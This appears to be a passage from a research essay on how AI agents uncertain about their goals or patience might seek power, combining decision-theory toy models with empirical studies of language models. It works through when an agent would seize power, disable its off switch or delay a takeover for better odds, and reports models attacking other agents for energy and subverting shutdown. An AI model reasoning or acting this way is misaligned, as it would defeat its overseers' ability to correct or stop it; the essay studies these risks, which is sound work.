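In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents to use two voting rules in gridworld versions of the trolley problem. In the simplest version, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it toward one bystander. Under a utilitarian theory, harm to anyone counts, while under a deontological theory, only harm the agent causes counts.

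Under Nash voting, each theory is a separate learner with the same number of votes to cast for or against actions, and the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory. In a trolley problem with only one decision, both learners cast all their votes, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When a second dilemma with unknown stakes followed, the learners sometimes saved votes for it.

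Nash voting was also poor at compromise. In a version with three options, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it toward two people, or do nothing. Pushing was best under the utilitarian theory and worst under the deontological one. Doing nothing was best under the deontological theory, and diverting was a middle option. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted the trolley. Under variance voting, which adds up the theories' values after equalizing their variances, it diverted the trolley when its credences in the two theories were close.

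Variance voting was vulnerable to irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories rejected. It increased the utilitarian theory's variance more than the other theory's, so rescaling by variance weakened the utilitarian preference for saving the larger group. The agent never chose doomsday, but it more often chose to do nothing. Nash voting did not have this problem.

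Under Nash voting, the modest goal would defeat a single attempt to seize power by 99 votes to 1. Over a longer period, it would have to keep a little over 1% of its budget in reserve, because the ambitious goal could save all its votes for the decisive moment. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry, though they did not test this, that one theory might create high-stakes situations to exhaust another's votes.

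The experiments were small, and the designers fixed the credences in advance. Ecoffet and Lehman hoped that others would try more realistic environments and let agents revise their own credences. Later work on related questions includes *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), on utilitarian and contractualist approaches to compromise, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

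### The worst case in inverse reward design

The lava-avoiding robot in an earlier example also did not choose its actions by expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their method inverse reward design because it works backwards from the reward function a designer wrote to the ones the designer might have meant. A candidate is likely if the behaviour that the written reward produces in training would also score well under the candidate. Training included no lava, so the robot was left unsure of lava's value.

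The researchers tested the method on grids in which about 5% of the squares were lava. In the easier tests, the robot could sense each type of terrain directly. One of these tests used two sensors that always agreed in training, but on new squares one detected the target and the other detected grass. A robot that took the written reward literally went to these squares, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no label for lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava more often than the literal one, though both did much worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and the target.

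These tests do not separate the effect of the robot's uncertainty from that of the worst-case rule, because the literal robot had neither, the cautious robot had both, and no robot was uncertain but maximized the average. To separate them, suppose a shortcut across lava saves 0.3, and the lava is equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The average value of the lava is 0, so an uncertain robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. So does a worst-case robot that is certain the lava is worth 0. Only a robot that is uncertain and plans for the worst case goes around, because the shortcut's worst-case value is −0.7. If the robot had thought lava was probably harmful, averaging could have been enough to make it go around.

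In the experiments, the robot was cautious about squares whose reward was uncertain, and how cautious it was depended on the rule for weighing candidate reward functions. That rule could make it more cautious than any single candidate would. In one version, the robot assumed the worst separately at each step, so it could judge one square by one reward function and the next square by another. In a preliminary comparison, this was considerably more reliable than finding the worst case for a whole route. The researchers suspect this was because the robot had only a sample of candidates, which was more likely to include a low reward for each terrain than a single candidate with low rewards for all of them.

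*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) infers a similar distribution but plans with its average, and acknowledges that this disregards the uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) keeps the risk aversion and lists several ways to implement it.

A worst-case rule still needs a common scale, and the wrong scale can make an agent seek power. On the raw numbers, the agent with the modest and ambitious goals gets at least 1 by staying and at least 0.9 by seizing power, so it stays. If both goals are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, staying is worth only 0.001 under the ambitious goal, while seizing power is worth 0.9 under both. The agent therefore tries to seize power, and would do so at any risk of failure below 99.9%. The same rescaling made an expected-value agent cautious, but it makes this agent reckless because the worst-case rule ignores the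 ambitious goal's low credence of 1%.

### Whether anything fixes the scale

If there were a fact about how two goals compare, the agent could use it instead of a convention. Gustafsson considers two possible sources of such a fact. The first is the agent's own overall judgements. If these satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and never rank an option lower than another when it is at least as good under every theory and better under one, they imply a particular exchange rate. But many sets of judgements meet these conditions, and they imply different rates.

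The other approach is a universal scale on which every theory measures value. Gustafsson replies that each theory would then have amplified versions, which rank everything identically but assign larger differences in value. Arguments for a theory do not favour one version over another, so the division of credence among them would be arbitrary, instead of the choice of scale. The agent in the example might be unsure whether its ambitious goal was worth up to 1,000 or up to 1,000,000, and it could not find out from any experiment on an agent certain of that goal.

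Whether an agent's candidate goals share a common scale depends on what makes a goal the agent's own. If its goal is the reward function used in training, the candidates are all hypotheses about the same scores, and a log of those scores could put them on one scale for situations that occurred in training. But if no training task involved a thousand units of resources, candidates that agree about every ordinary task could still differ enormously in how they value that outcome. If its goal is what it will later pursue, forecasts of how it would act once certain of that goal can't fix the scale, because multiplying all of a known goal's values by the same positive number doesn't change what the agent does. If its goal is what it would endorse on reflection, reflection might settle how to trade one aim against another, and the agent would then have found a single goal with several weighted parts.

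Another possibility is to compare goals using a resource that is useful under all of them. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed making a dollar worth the same under every theory. In the example, this comparison fails because an extra unit has no value under the modest goal. If losing the unit the agent already has is instead treated as equally bad under both goals, the result is the same as using the raw numbers, and the ambitious goal dominates. The commenter later decided the proposal was unsuitable for moral uncertainty. If a theory has diminishing returns, spending less on it makes each dollar more valuable under that theory, which reduces the theory's weight and leads the person to spend even less on it.

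An agent that acts while unsure of its goal has, in practice, an exchange rate between its candidate goals, and observers could estimate it. If they knew its credences and found that it would risk its one unit only when the chance of failure was below 1%, they could work out how much weight it gave the ambitious goal. Knowing the weight would help them predict the agent's behaviour but would not show that the weight was correct.

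The same commenter suggested dividing some resources among the theories now and leaving most of the negotiation until people better understand how to combine the theories. For an agent that expects to make progress on this question, uncertainty about the scale is a separate source of option value. It gives the agent a reason to protect its resources and not risk them on seizing power when only one choice of scale would justify doing so.

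## Doubt about how much the future counts

An agent can know its reward function but not its discount factor, meaning that it knows exactly what it values but not how patient to be about getting it. The earlier argument that an agent in permanent doubt acts on a single average reward function doesn't cover this case, because it depends on the assumption that all the candidate goals share one discount factor.

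### Averaging discount factors

Suppose an agent has 90% credence that its discount factor is 0.5 and 10% credence that it is 0.99. The mean of the two is 0.549, and it might seem natural to treat the agent as if it had that discount factor. A reward ten steps away would then be worth 0.549¹⁰, or about 0.0025 of a reward now. But an agent that maximizes expected value works out what the delayed reward is worth under each candidate, and only then takes the average:

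0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.0009 + 0.0904 ≈ 0.091

This is about 37 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the patient candidate. The next table shows how the agent's implied patience changes with the delay.

| Delay in steps | Value now of a reward of 1 | Factor for one more step of delay | Share of the value due to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.549 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.878 | 77% |
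| 10 | 0.091 | 0.985 | 99% |

The discount factor for one more step is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.99. Each candidate's weight is its credence multiplied by the discounting it has already applied. At the start the weights are 9 to 1 in favour of 0.5, but each step multiplies that ratio by 0.5/0.99, which nearly halves it. Weitzman (1998) proved the general result for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. As the delay grows, the implied rate falls to the lowest rate that has any probability, which corresponds to the highest discount factor.

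Weitzman studied the return on capital over centuries, which matters for projects such as limiting climate change. That return depends on facts about the world, such as how fast technology improves, whereas an agent's patience is part of its goal. This difference affects how much of the economic argument applies to an agent that is unsure how patient it is.

### Consuming and building

An invented example illustrates what the averaging implies for power. An agent can "consume", which pays 1 at every step, or "build", which pays nothing for ten steps and 3 at every step after that. Building represents any period of gathering resources before using them. An agent that is sure of its discount factor γ builds if 3γ¹⁰ > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.896.

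| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Consume, discounted sum | 2 | 100 |
| Build, discounted sum | 0.006 | 271.3 |
| Consume, sum × (1 − γ) | 1 | 1 |
| Build, sum × (1 − γ) | 0.003 | 2.71 |

If the agent averages the raw discounted sums, building gains 171.3 under the patient candidate and loses only about 2 under the impatient one, so the agent builds if its credence in 0.99 exceeds about 1.2%. If it first multiplies each candidate's sums by 1 − γ, building gains 1.71 and loses almost 1, and the threshold rises to about 37%. An agent with 10% credence in 0.99 therefore builds if it uses the raw sums and consumes if it rescales them.

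The first scale gives a single reward received now the same value under every candidate. The second gives a steady, endless stream of rewards the same value under every candidate. Both seem reasonable, but their thresholds move further apart as the patient candidate becomes more patient. If its discount factor is 0.999 instead of 0.99, the threshold drops to 0.1% on the first scale, but on the second it is still about 34% and can never fall below 33%.

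*Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman, 2009) examines an extreme case of uncertainty about the discount rate. A steady stream of 1 per year, discounted at a rate ρ, is worth 1/ρ, so a small chance that ρ is close to zero can greatly raise the average value. In Weitzman's model, the possible harm from climate change also becomes more uncertain over time. He proved that the expected discounted harm then grows without limit as the time horizon lengthens, even if the probability density of ρ at zero is zero. He acknowledged that he had "reverse engineered" the example to produce this result.

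The choice of scale matters little for rewards in the far future. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the initial weights 450 to 1 in favour of 0.5, instead of 9 to 1, but the ratio still nearly halves at each step, so the implied factor reaches 0.985 only about six steps later. On any fixed scale, the largest candidate factor eventually determines how the agent compares two distant rewards. Whether it also determines what the agent does today depends on the scale, because consuming yields its reward early.

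### Present values and future values

Economists faced a similar problem when Christian Gollier reversed Weitzman's calculation. Weitzman converted future benefits into present ones and averaged, while Gollier converted present costs into future ones. For the agent above, a reward now is worth 1,024 rewards ten steps later if γ is 0.5, and 1.1 if γ is 0.99. The average, weighted by probability, is about 922, so the later reward is worth about 0.0011 of the present one, compared with 0.091 by Weitzman's method. As the delay grows, the implied discount rate rises toward that of the least patient candidate.

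Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the conflict for interest rates. In their model, a person decides on a small investment just before learning the interest rate, then saves and spends optimally at that rate. Such a person is indifferent between a little more consumption now and the larger amount it would grow into later. If one weights each possible interest rate by how much extra consumption would matter to the person at that rate, calculations using present and future values agree, and the discount rate declines toward its lowest possible value. With logarithmic utility, a common choice, Weitzman's original formula is exactly right.

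This resolution doesn't help an agent that is unsure how patient it is. The person in Gollier and Weitzman's model has one utility function and faces several possible interest rates, so the gains in every case are already on a common scale. The agent has several candidate utility functions and no market where it could trade rewards under one for rewards under another, so present values and future values are just two more ways of choosing a scale.

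### Changing plans

Suppose the agent can choose when to start building and consumes until then. With 10% credence in a discount factor of 0.99 and unscaled sums, it expects 27.1 from building at once, 11.8 from never building, and 28.2 from starting after three steps, which is the best delay. Consuming for those three steps gives most of the value available under the impatient candidate, and waiting loses little under the patient one.

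After the three steps, the agent may apply the same 90% and 10% again, counting time from the new date. It then faces the same choice and again prefers to wait three steps. An agent that does this at every date never builds, and ends up with the option it ranked last. If it foresees this, it has a reason to commit itself, either by building at once or by preventing its later self from reconsidering.

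Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that keeps putting off work it plans to start at the next step, a problem he calls the Procrastinator's Peril. The agent values play with a discount factor of 0.5 and work with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing for one step and then working forever is worth 3.20, while working from the start is worth 3.00, so the agent plays first. It makes the same choice at every step, so it plays forever and gets only 1.00. Pitis proves that if discount factors can differ, no single reward function over the original states and actions can in general combine the goals consistently. The agent also has to keep track of its past, and he shows that one extra number for each goal is enough.

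Jackson and Yariv proved a related result for groups in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. If people discount at different rates and must share one stream of consumption, every efficient way of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates the outcome. In their laboratory experiments, fewer than 2% of the people who chose on behalf of a group were consistent over time. In *Collective Time Preferences*, they draw the same conclusion about a single decision maker with several "personalities", which is closer to an agent with several candidate goals.

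Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this result depends on an extra assumption, time invariance, which requires the group to rank future streams the same way at every date. Without this assumption, the group can be consistent by multiplying each person's weight by their discount factor at every step. They also point out that the laboratory subjects made one-off choices and never had the chance to change a plan, so the experiments did not test consistency directly.

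The same rule works for the agent. After three steps, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.9 × 0.5³ and 0.1 × 0.99³, which gives the patient candidate 46% of the total. With that weight, the agent prefers to build immediately, as it had planned. The weights shift even though the agent has learned nothing about its patience, because it still discounts from the original date and most of the value under the impatient candidate falls in the steps that have already passed.

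Millner and Heal illustrate the alternative with 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who starts over ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unfair. An agent that restarts its calculation at every step treats its patient candidate the way this planner treats Bertha.

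If the agent had one known goal, discounting from a new date would only rescale that goal and wouldn't change the agent's choices. With several candidate discount factors, the new date rescales each candidate by a different amount, which changes their relative weights. A fixed plan avoids this, but it needs a starting date. For the twins, the obvious date is the day of the inheritance. An AI system could count from the end of its training, the start of a task or the moment it first noticed its doubt. The later the date, the less patient the system will be.

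Millner and Heal think that time invariance describes successive groups of people better than it describes a single group. Their example is a country where each generation decides how much oil to extract. An AI system that starts every session with the same credences and no record of its earlier plans would resemble those generations. It might keep putting off a long project that it considered worthwhile in every session.

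### The risk of shutdown

A discount factor can also represent the probability of surviving each step, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. An agent that cares equally about all times but has a 1% chance of being shut down at every step behaves as if its discount factor were 0.99.

If the agent is also impatient, its discount factor is multiplied by its chance of surviving each step. With a 5% risk of shutdown per step, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes about 0.94, and the credence in the patient candidate needed to favor building rises from 1.2% to 15% on the unscaled sums. Above a risk of about 9.5% per step, consuming is better even under the patient candidate, so no credence in it is high enough to favor building. These results assume that shutdown ends everything the agent values. If people replace the agent with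 a system that has the same goal, the rewards may continue, and the risk of replacement is then no reason to discount them.

Danger discourages building only if the agent can't do anything about the danger. At a risk of 10% per step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 expects a total of about 9 from consuming. If it could remove the risk and build, it would expect 271. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would raise its expected total only from 1.8 to 2 by removing the same risk. The threat of shutdown can therefore make a patient agent try to disable the off switch if that is easy enough, or give up long projects if it isn't.

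The agent may not know how large the risk is. Fedus and colleagues build on a 1998 result by Peter Sozou, who studied an unknown but constant risk. If the agent's beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per unit of time, its expected chance of surviving for a time t is 1/(1 + 0.1t), a hyperbolic discount function that falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The chance of surviving for 100 units of time is about 9%, compared with 0.005% if the agent were certain that the risk was 0.1. As in Weitzman's argument, the lowest-risk possibilities account for most of the expected chance of surviving into the distant future.

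An agent that is unsure of its chance of survival gets evidence about it by surviving, whereas an agent that is unsure of its patience gets no such evidence. Suppose an agent does not discount at all, but has 90% credence that its chance of surviving each step is 0.5 and 10% credence that it is 0.99. After it has survived three steps, Bayes' rule raises its credence in the safer possibility to 46%. The consistent plan gives that possibility the same weight, because the calculation is the same, so an agent that updates correctly on its own survival sticks to its plan without any special rule. There is also no problem of scale, because survival probabilities are ordinary probabilities applied to a single goal. The unscaled sums are therefore the right ones, and a credence of 1.2% in the safer possibility is enough to make building worthwhile.

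Such an agent becomes more patient the longer it survives. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the update for a family of beliefs. In Sozou's case, an expected risk of 0.1 falls to 0.05 after ten units of time without a shutdown. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, note that people often behave in the opposite way. In February, a person might plan to spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 rather than eight hours on April 15, but put it off when April 1 arrives. Someone with Sozou's beliefs would become more determined to do it on April 1, because the job had not gone away in the meantime. Similarly, an AI system that people had left running for a long time could come to expect that they would leave it alone, and so begin projects it would not have risked at first.

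### Patience in the power-seeking theorems

The case for power-seeking in Turner and colleagues' theorems is strongest when agents are patient. If the discount factor γ is 0, an optimal agent goes to whichever next state has the highest reward and ignores everything beyond it. If the rewards of all states are independent and have the same distribution, the agent in their small example is then as likely to enter the left-hand room as the right-hand one, even though the right-hand room offers more choice later. The gap between the two rooms' POWER also widens as γ rises. The right-hand room's POWER is always 2/3, while the left-hand room's is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, about 0.61 when γ is 0.5, and about 0.58 when γ is near 1.

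One of their main results, about actions that open up a relabelled copy of another action's options, holds for every discount factor γ, but they describe the symmetry it requires as hard to satisfy. The broader results, including the one about Pac-Man avoiding death, are for agents that maximize their long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave for future work the question of how the actions that are optimal at γ = 1 relate to those that are optimal just below it. They conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

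The paper does not discuss agents that are unsure of their discount factor γ, but its first result extends to them if they choose one fixed rule for what to do in each state. Averaging over the possible values of γ changes only how much weight each state's reward gets, so the argument from swapping rewards still applies.

The long-run results also depend on how the agent scales its discounted sums of reward. If it leaves them unscaled, even a small credence in a discount factor γ close enough to 1 makes long-run average reward decide the choice, unless the options are equally good in the long run. If it multiplies each sum by 1 − γ, the long run counts only in proportion to the agent's credence that γ is close to 1.

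The definition of POWER includes a similar scaling factor, (1 − γ)/γ. Averaged over reward functions, the future from the right-hand room is worth more than the future from shutdown by 1/6 if γ is 0.5, and by 16.5 if γ is 0.99. The difference in POWER is 1/6 in both cases, even though the agent with a γ of 0.99 would give up 99 times as much immediate reward to avoid shutdown.

### Reasons to think one is patient

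An agent's credence in patience could be higher than 10%. If its goal is whatever it would endorse on reflection, it can consult the debate about whether welfare should count for less just because it comes later. Weitzman put the appropriate discount rate for future generations "somewhere between zero and very roughly about 1% per year", and observed that a notable minority of distinguished economists favoured a rate close to zero. A rate of 1% per year is a discount factor of about 0.99 per year, so anyone who accepts a rate in that range counts as patient in the consume-or-build example. An agent that gave weight to these views would probably have a credence in patience above even the 37% threshold.

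A discount factor of 0.99 in a training log does not establish how patient the resulting system is. Fedus and colleagues note that developers adjust this number partly because it affects how stable training is. The system's patience also depends on how long each step lasts. At 0.99 per step, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and 69 steps may take only seconds for a system that takes many actions a minute.

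If the agent's goal is whatever it will later pursue, it could try to infer from its own choices how much it values later rewards. But an agent that has always expected to be shut down soon will take early rewards whether or not it cares about the distant future. Its choices would reveal how patient it is only once it believed it was safe from shutdown, and by then it might already have begun to build up power.

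Patience can also lead an agent to delay a takeover attempt. Suppose an agent could attempt a takeover now with a 90% chance of success, or in ten steps with a 95% chance. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting reduces the value of the attempt from 0.90 to 0.86, so the agent acts now. With a discount factor of 0.999, waiting raises the value to 0.94, so the agent waits. The delay gives people more time to notice the danger, but the attempt is also more likely to succeed.

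## Whether AI systems hold and act on doubts about their goals

An AI system can be unsure of its goal, or of how patient it is, only if it has a goal. The formal arguments assume that it does. Thorstad points out that many arguments for power-seeking assume that AI systems have goals and optimize them roughly as an expected utility maximizer does. He says this "may not be obvious" but does not pursue the point. Researchers have since begun to test how well the assumption fits language models.

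### Rewards and habits

Reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust a model's parameters, which makes the computations that came before the reward more likely to happen again. Turner argued in 2022 that reward can do this without becoming the model's goal, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) restates the point. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might learn to run the tests before it stops, or to imitate code that passed. It could do either without having a goal of getting reward or of maximizing anything else.

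*Misalignment or misuse?* also replies that training of this kind doesn't rule out planning, which is a particularly flexible way to solve tasks. A system that plans should be able to work out that power would be useful, however it learned to plan. This is a good reason to expect some power-seeking from capable systems, but it doesn't show that they have a lasting goal of their own. A language model can plan carefully toward the task in its prompt and then toward something quite different in the next conversation.

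### How coherent models' choices are

If a model's choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe it as having a utility function, however training produced those choices. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes research finding that larger models chose more consistently between pairs of outcomes and better satisfied the properties that expected utility theory requires.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They ranked seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from least to most desirable, then had models choose 20 times between each version and each of 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The 16 model configurations kept the full order in 59.5% of cases on average. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, did so in 80.1%.

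The test is strict, since a version that wins 48% of the time fails if the one below it won 50%. A curve that never changed direction still fitted the results closely. But when models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time, so they could recognize the order but didn't apply it consistently elsewhere. Reasoning helped more than size, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25% to 58%, while the largest scored 41% without reasoning.

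Doubt about goals would not explain these failures. An agent in permanent doubt acts on the average of its candidate goals, and if every candidate favours the more desirable version, so does the average. The failures therefore count against describing these models as expected utility maximizers, whether or not they are sure of their goals. A perfect score wouldn't show that a model was sure of its goal, because an average of goals produces choices as consistent as a single goal does. To detect doubt, an experimenter would have to give the model information about its goal and see whether its choices changed.

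It is also unclear whether AI systems are motivated by how they rank outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, inferred seven models' rankings from their choices, and the rankings predicted further choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time.

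The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore it entirely. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. The most natural reading is that a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. If so, researchers can't use the outcomes a model says it prefers to infer what it would do to gain power.

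Language model agents can also drift from their assigned goals. *Technical Report* (2025) found that every agent tested did so under adversarial pressure. The agents drifted more after spending longer on instrumental steps, though a prompt that stressed the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the drift. This complicates the idea that an agent will gather power first and use it for its goal later, because gathering power may itself weaken the goal. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) also notes that models' personas drift over long sessions, but expects pressure toward coherence to grow as developers train for it and give models longer tasks.

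### Acting on a credence

Language models fit the other half of the expected-utility model, the credences, rather better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at certain odds. If a model acts on a degree of belief, a single number for each case should predict all its answers about that case.

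For the most capable models, a degree of belief inferred from some of a model's answers correctly ranked its other answers about 80% to 95% of the time. The method also worked well on types of questions and subjects that the researchers had not used to fit it. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The credence a model reports may differ from the one that guides its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's decision about a patient helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the model's stated probability. It did, so the decision reflected information missing from the stated probability, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

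Both studies concern uncertainty about the world. In many of Smolin and Wilder's questions, the prompt also told the model how bad each kind of error would be. An agent that is unsure of its goal has to judge that itself and is unsure of the answer. The results suggest that capable models could do the arithmetic in the workshop example if given the table, but they don't show that models have credences about their own goals to put in it.

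### Predicting their own behaviour

If an AI's goal is whatever it will later pursue, its ability to predict its own behaviour is a fair test of how well it knows that goal. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this ability in twelve model configurations, using nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and cheating on tasks. In one evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, for each of many academic subjects, and then asked the model to predict those rates.

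When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Seeing their own record in other situations raised this to 0.19, and seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when the researchers showed models the same questions and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted each model's behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. The average behaviour of other models predicted it better still, at 0.53, so the behaviour was not too erratic to predict.

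Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting themselves. Where they improved, they improved just as much at predicting other models. In the evaluations of agents on long tasks, the models saw only the opening situation, so their predictions may have been poor partly because such tasks are hard to foresee.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A model with this bias would underestimate the chance that it has a goal its developers would reject, and so would find the wager for seeking power less attractive than it should.

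A model can be wrong about itself without having any doubts, however. In the test of giving in to pushback, Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject. A model that is wrong like this is not weighing several candidate goals, so the arguments about uncertain agents don't apply to it. It would act like an agent that knew its goal until it noticed itself behaving in a way it hadn't expected.

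### Awareness of trained-in behaviour

Models describe themselves better when training has changed them drastically. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of data can make a model harmful even on unrelated subjects. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves, without showing them examples of their behaviour.

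The models trained on wrong trivia answers averaged 0.71 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and rated themselves 0.62. Across 15 versions of the models, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. After the corrective training, the trivia models' measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell to 0.14. The smaller models in particular stayed more harmful than they rated themselves.

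This result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's near-zero correlation. They asked each model where it would behave worse, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed enormously in overall harmfulness. The harmful versions may also have called themselves harmful without any insight, because training had pushed them toward a character that would say so. This would also explain the results for the corrected models if the second round of training changed their self-descriptions faster than their behavior.

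Other work suggests that this awareness is narrow. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) induced it with a very small addition to a model's weights, but it was specific to one domain at a time. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour the records covered, but the training also changed that behaviour, so a model could end up describing what it used to do.

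### Introspection

A model might also learn about its goal by examining its own internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model. He then added that pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

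In another experiment, which bears more directly on goals, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that it was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer evidently drew on a record of what it had been about to do, which is rudimentary knowledge of its own intentions. The experiment also shows that someone with access to the model's internals can falsify that record.

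How much introspection researchers find in a model depends on how they prompt it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost never reported an injected concept, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detecting one. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injected concepts it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with very few extra false alarms. A model may therefore have information about itself that it does not report.

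Still, noticing a concept at a particular moment is very different from knowing a goal. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that knowing a goal may be harder because a tendency that appears only across many situations exists in the model's weights as a whole, and no single step of its processing has to represent it. If an AI's goal is such a tendency, even reliable introspection about its current thoughts might not reveal the goal.

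### Behaviour without a clear goal

None of these studies measures whether a model seeks more or less power when it is unsure of its goal. Two others come closer by giving models no task.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six leading models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, with a private memory and a way to message a human operator. In seven of the 18 runs the agents invented projects, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. In four they ran experiments on themselves, and in seven they philosophized about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy, while Grok 4 did a different kind of thing each time.

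One Gemini agent began by asking the operator about its purpose. It later predicted that its first act in the next cycle would be to send a message, but instead it reread its notes about itself. This was about as close as any agent in these runs came to inquiring into its goal. Most agents quickly found something to do, but they had no way to gain resources, and the prompt required them to "proactively choose what to explore", which discouraged waiting. The number of messages they sent ranged from fewer than one per run for o3 to more than eight for Claude Sonnet 4.

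In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where they could gather energy. Moving used energy, and agents that ran out died. The prompt gave no objective. It only described the available actions, which in some experiments included reproducing, sharing energy and attacking other agents to steal theirs. Agents gathered energy and reproduced without being told to. When two agents had little energy left and no source of more, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, the two Gemini models in 50% and the two Claude models in none. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

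Calling the situation a game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. Such a large effect from one change of wording suggests that the agents were responding as much to the kind of story they seemed to be in as to any settled preference for survival. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had only about six trials.

Without instructions, these agents were not necessarily in extreme doubt about their goals. They may have had no goal to be unsure of, or they may have adopted one from the prompt as soon as they read words such as "energy" and "attack". The experiment also had no comparison group with a stated goal, so it can't show whether leaving the goal out made agents seek resources more or less. Models with clear instructions can also resist control. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which several leading models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism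 to finish a task.

### What a direct test would vary

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) uses a design that other researchers could adapt. Jaipersaud and Creager assigned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could preserve only by doing something harmful. From separate comparisons, they estimated how important the model rated each goal and how severe it rated each harm. The sum of these two ratings explained more than half of the variation in its choices on combinations of goal and harm that they had held back. A more important goal moved the model toward the harmful act by about the same amount whatever the harm was.

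The researchers also separated refusals from responses that reached no decision. When the model had to discover the conflict by reading through a simulated mailbox, it rarely did harm, but mostly because it never reached a decision. This distinction would matter in a test of doubt, because an agent that asks for guidance and one that gets confused could both look restrained.

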